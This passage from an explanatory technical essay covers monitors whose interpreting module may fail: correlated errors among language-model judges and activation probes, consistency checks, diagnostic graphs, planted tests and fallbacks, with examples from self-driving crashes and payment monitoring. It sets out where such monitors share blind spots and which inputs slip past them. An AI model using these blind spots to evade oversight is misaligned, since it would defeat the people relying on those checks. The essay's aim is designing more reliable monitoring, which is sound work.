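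Less capable judges can therefore add independence that another leading model doesn't. The errors of a commercial model and an open model had a correlation of only 0.07. But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. On one test set, the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone were right 93.3% of the time. On another set, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the leading models 68.0%.

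### Shared errors among probes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the same problem for activation probes. They gave true and false claims to 15 open models and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that probability is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

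In their written answers, the two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims. With probes that read the hidden states, the figure fell to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate, which reduced the p₁p₂ part from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). An operator who adds a probe to a language-model judge because the probe "looks inside" the model should therefore expect better accuracy, but should not assume that two probes will fail on different cases.

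These figures allow a more realistic estimate for the design in which each check has its own translator. Suppose two translators each miss 5% of dangerous events, and their errors have a correlation of 0.28. They then both miss the same 0.05² + 0.28 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.6% of events. That is about six times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent, but less than a third of the 5% that one translator misses alone, so a second translator is still worth having.

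### Which differences help

Engineers can require two teams to work in different ways. In an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model by Littlewood and Miller, which Littlewood and colleagues describe, each method has its own difficulty, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). Averaging the product over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent translators would. The table shows this for two translators that each fail on half of the 2% of inputs that are hard for them.

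| Share of one translator's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1% | 0.125% |
| 2%, as expected by chance | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0% | 1% | 0% |

Many differences that are easy to introduce have little effect on the overlap. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style. When they trained a model twice with different random seeds, the second copy added only 0.11 of an independent judge. Gorbett and colleagues trained pairs of probes on separate halves of the data. This lowered the correlation by 0.04 for one kind of probe and made no difference for the other.

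Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes of one kind from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Even adding a different kind of judge, such as a decision model, may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models made correlated errors, so combining them in a cascade gained little.

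Checking against a different source of information is more promising. Aircraft carry instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles, and lidar, which supplies its own light, can detect a pedestrian who is too poorly lit for a camera to see. The system has to keep the outputs separate until it compares them, whereas Uber's car merged them into a single label.

The second translator can also look for a different concept. A detector for "anything solid in the car's path" doesn't need to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. It will also stop the car for some harmless objects, so it suits an emergency brake better than ordinary driving. A check can avoid translation if the raw state is readable. For example, if a bank's ledger records who authorised each payment, ordinary code can compare those records with the payment monitor's output. This check won't repeat the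 monitor's misreading of a customer's message, but it will fail if the ledger is wrong.

### Consistency checks

Engineers can also look for signs of error without knowing the right answer. A pedestrian should not vanish between two camera frames or move 20 metres in a tenth of a second, and the camera and lidar should detect the same obstacles. In Tempe, the label for the woman changed repeatedly in under five seconds, which a check that compared labels over time could have flagged.

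Checks that compare several frames take time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a camera that takes ten frames a second, covers two metres per frame. A check that waits for five frames to rule out a momentary glitch therefore leaves the car ten metres less in which to brake.

Another method examines the network's internal activity, because its stated confidence is not enough. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit for about 4,000 of them. The monitor they describe records which neurons in one layer are active for each training image. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every recorded pattern by more than a chosen number of neurons. An unfamiliar pattern is only indirect evidence of a mistake, because the network may handle a strange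 image correctly or get an ordinary one wrong.

### Diagnostic graphs

A single disagreement shows that some part is wrong but not which one. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many tests in a diagnostic graph, which connects each test to the faults that could make it fail. In the paper's simplest example, a fusion module combines the obstacles from a lidar detector and a camera detector. One test compares the lidar's obstacles with the camera's, and another compares the camera's with the combined list. If both tests fail, a camera fault alone could explain both failures, and one of the paper's algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results.

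The smallest explanation can be wrong. If the lidar detector misses an obstacle and the fusion module follows the lidar, both tests also fail, even though the camera is right. Antonante and colleagues therefore offer versions of their method that use the probability of each test result or learn from examples of past faults. These versions can also link graphs from successive moments, which slightly improved the results.

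They tested the methods in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and recreated several realistic faults. Some of the algorithms identified faults more accurately than common alternatives, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. They usually ran in less than five milliseconds. The results are encouraging for a monitor that treats each module as a black box, but the tests covered only faults that the engineers had thought to simulate.

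If both detectors miss the same obstacle, their outputs agree and the test passes. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that produce the same wrong label. A consistent mistranslation can also pass every check that compares outputs over time. If a network always outputs "red light" for a pedestrian, its output doesn't flicker or jump between frames.

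### What agreement can prove

Gorbett and colleagues show that a consistency check can establish a guaranteed minimum for the rate of errors that two language models share. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to know which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor.

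Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so they don't both contradict themselves. If both reject it, their answers look the same as a confident agreement on the truth. More unlabelled answers of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because the same answers would be correct if the other claim were true.

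On three of the datasets, the floor accounted for only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors. The researchers had trained these probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers. Training a translator to be consistent can therefore remove the contradictions that would have exposed its mistakes.

### Planted tests

A planted test sends a known event through the live system to check that it triggers an alarm. Engineers might put a dummy pedestrian in front of a car or have a scripted customer cause an unapproved payment from a test account. The event has to enter as raw input, because typing "payment without approval" into the rule would test the rule but skip the translator.

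If the system misses a share m of such events, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 1%, this probability falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 passes in a row, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Successes needed for 95% confidence | Successes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
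| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/m tests. If one test fails, the operator needs 473 tests in total to support the same 1% limit. If engineers change the translator in response, Littlewood and colleagues' cautious advice is to treat it as new and restart the count. Updating the monitored model has a similar effect. At ten tests a day, reaching 299 tests takes a month, so an operator who updates the model every week would never reach that number.

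High reliability is sometimes achievable, though. Littlewood and colleagues report that the shutdown software for England's Sizewell B nuclear reactor completed a test of about 46,000 demands. Planted tests can also find severe failures quickly. If an update makes a translator miss half of all events, five planted tests have a 97% chance of revealing the problem.

The arithmetic assumes that the test events are a fair sample of the real ones. In the earlier example, 2% of images are hard, and the translator misses half of them. A fair sample of 299 images would include about six hard ones, and the translator would probably miss some of them. If engineers choose only clear daytime images, the translator passes every test but still misses 1% of pedestrians in use. Running the same image 299 times is effectively one test if the network always gives the same output for the same input.

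People are also likely to leave out events they don't understand. Knight and Leveson suggest that if programmers tend to make a certain mistake, the people who write the tests may well make it too. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. Engineers can reduce this problem by drawing test events from real incidents and near misses, including those from other operators. A fixed set of tests gives little evidence about manipulated inputs, since an attacker will look for an event that isn't in it.

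### What to do when the translator may be failing

When a planted test fails or sensors disagree, the system must still respond, even though it has no trustworthy concept to act on. Antonante and colleagues deliberately leave the response open because it depends on the fault and the system. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that each ran a pair of separately written programs. When the pair controlling railway signals around Gothenburg disagreed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could land using backup procedures.

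Both systems had a fallback that didn't require knowing which program was right. A payment monitor can have one too. Suppose a service handles 10,000 payments a day, and two approval detectors disagree about 2% of them. The service can hold those 200 payments until a person has checked them. The reviewer should read the original conversation and the bank's records, because the detectors' output is in doubt. If the last planted test failed, the service would have to hold every payment, including those on which the detectors agree.

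A safe fallback is harder to find for a moving car. Braking hard in fast traffic may cause a crash, and handing control to a person works only if they have time to react. The operator in Tempe got an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. If a car slows down and leaves more space as soon as its sensor readings begin to conflict, a later stop is less dangerous and a driver or remote operator has more time to react.

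The fallback also must not depend on the suspect output. The Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over because its software had misidentified where the impact occurred. A rule to stay still after any contact with a person would not have depended on the location.
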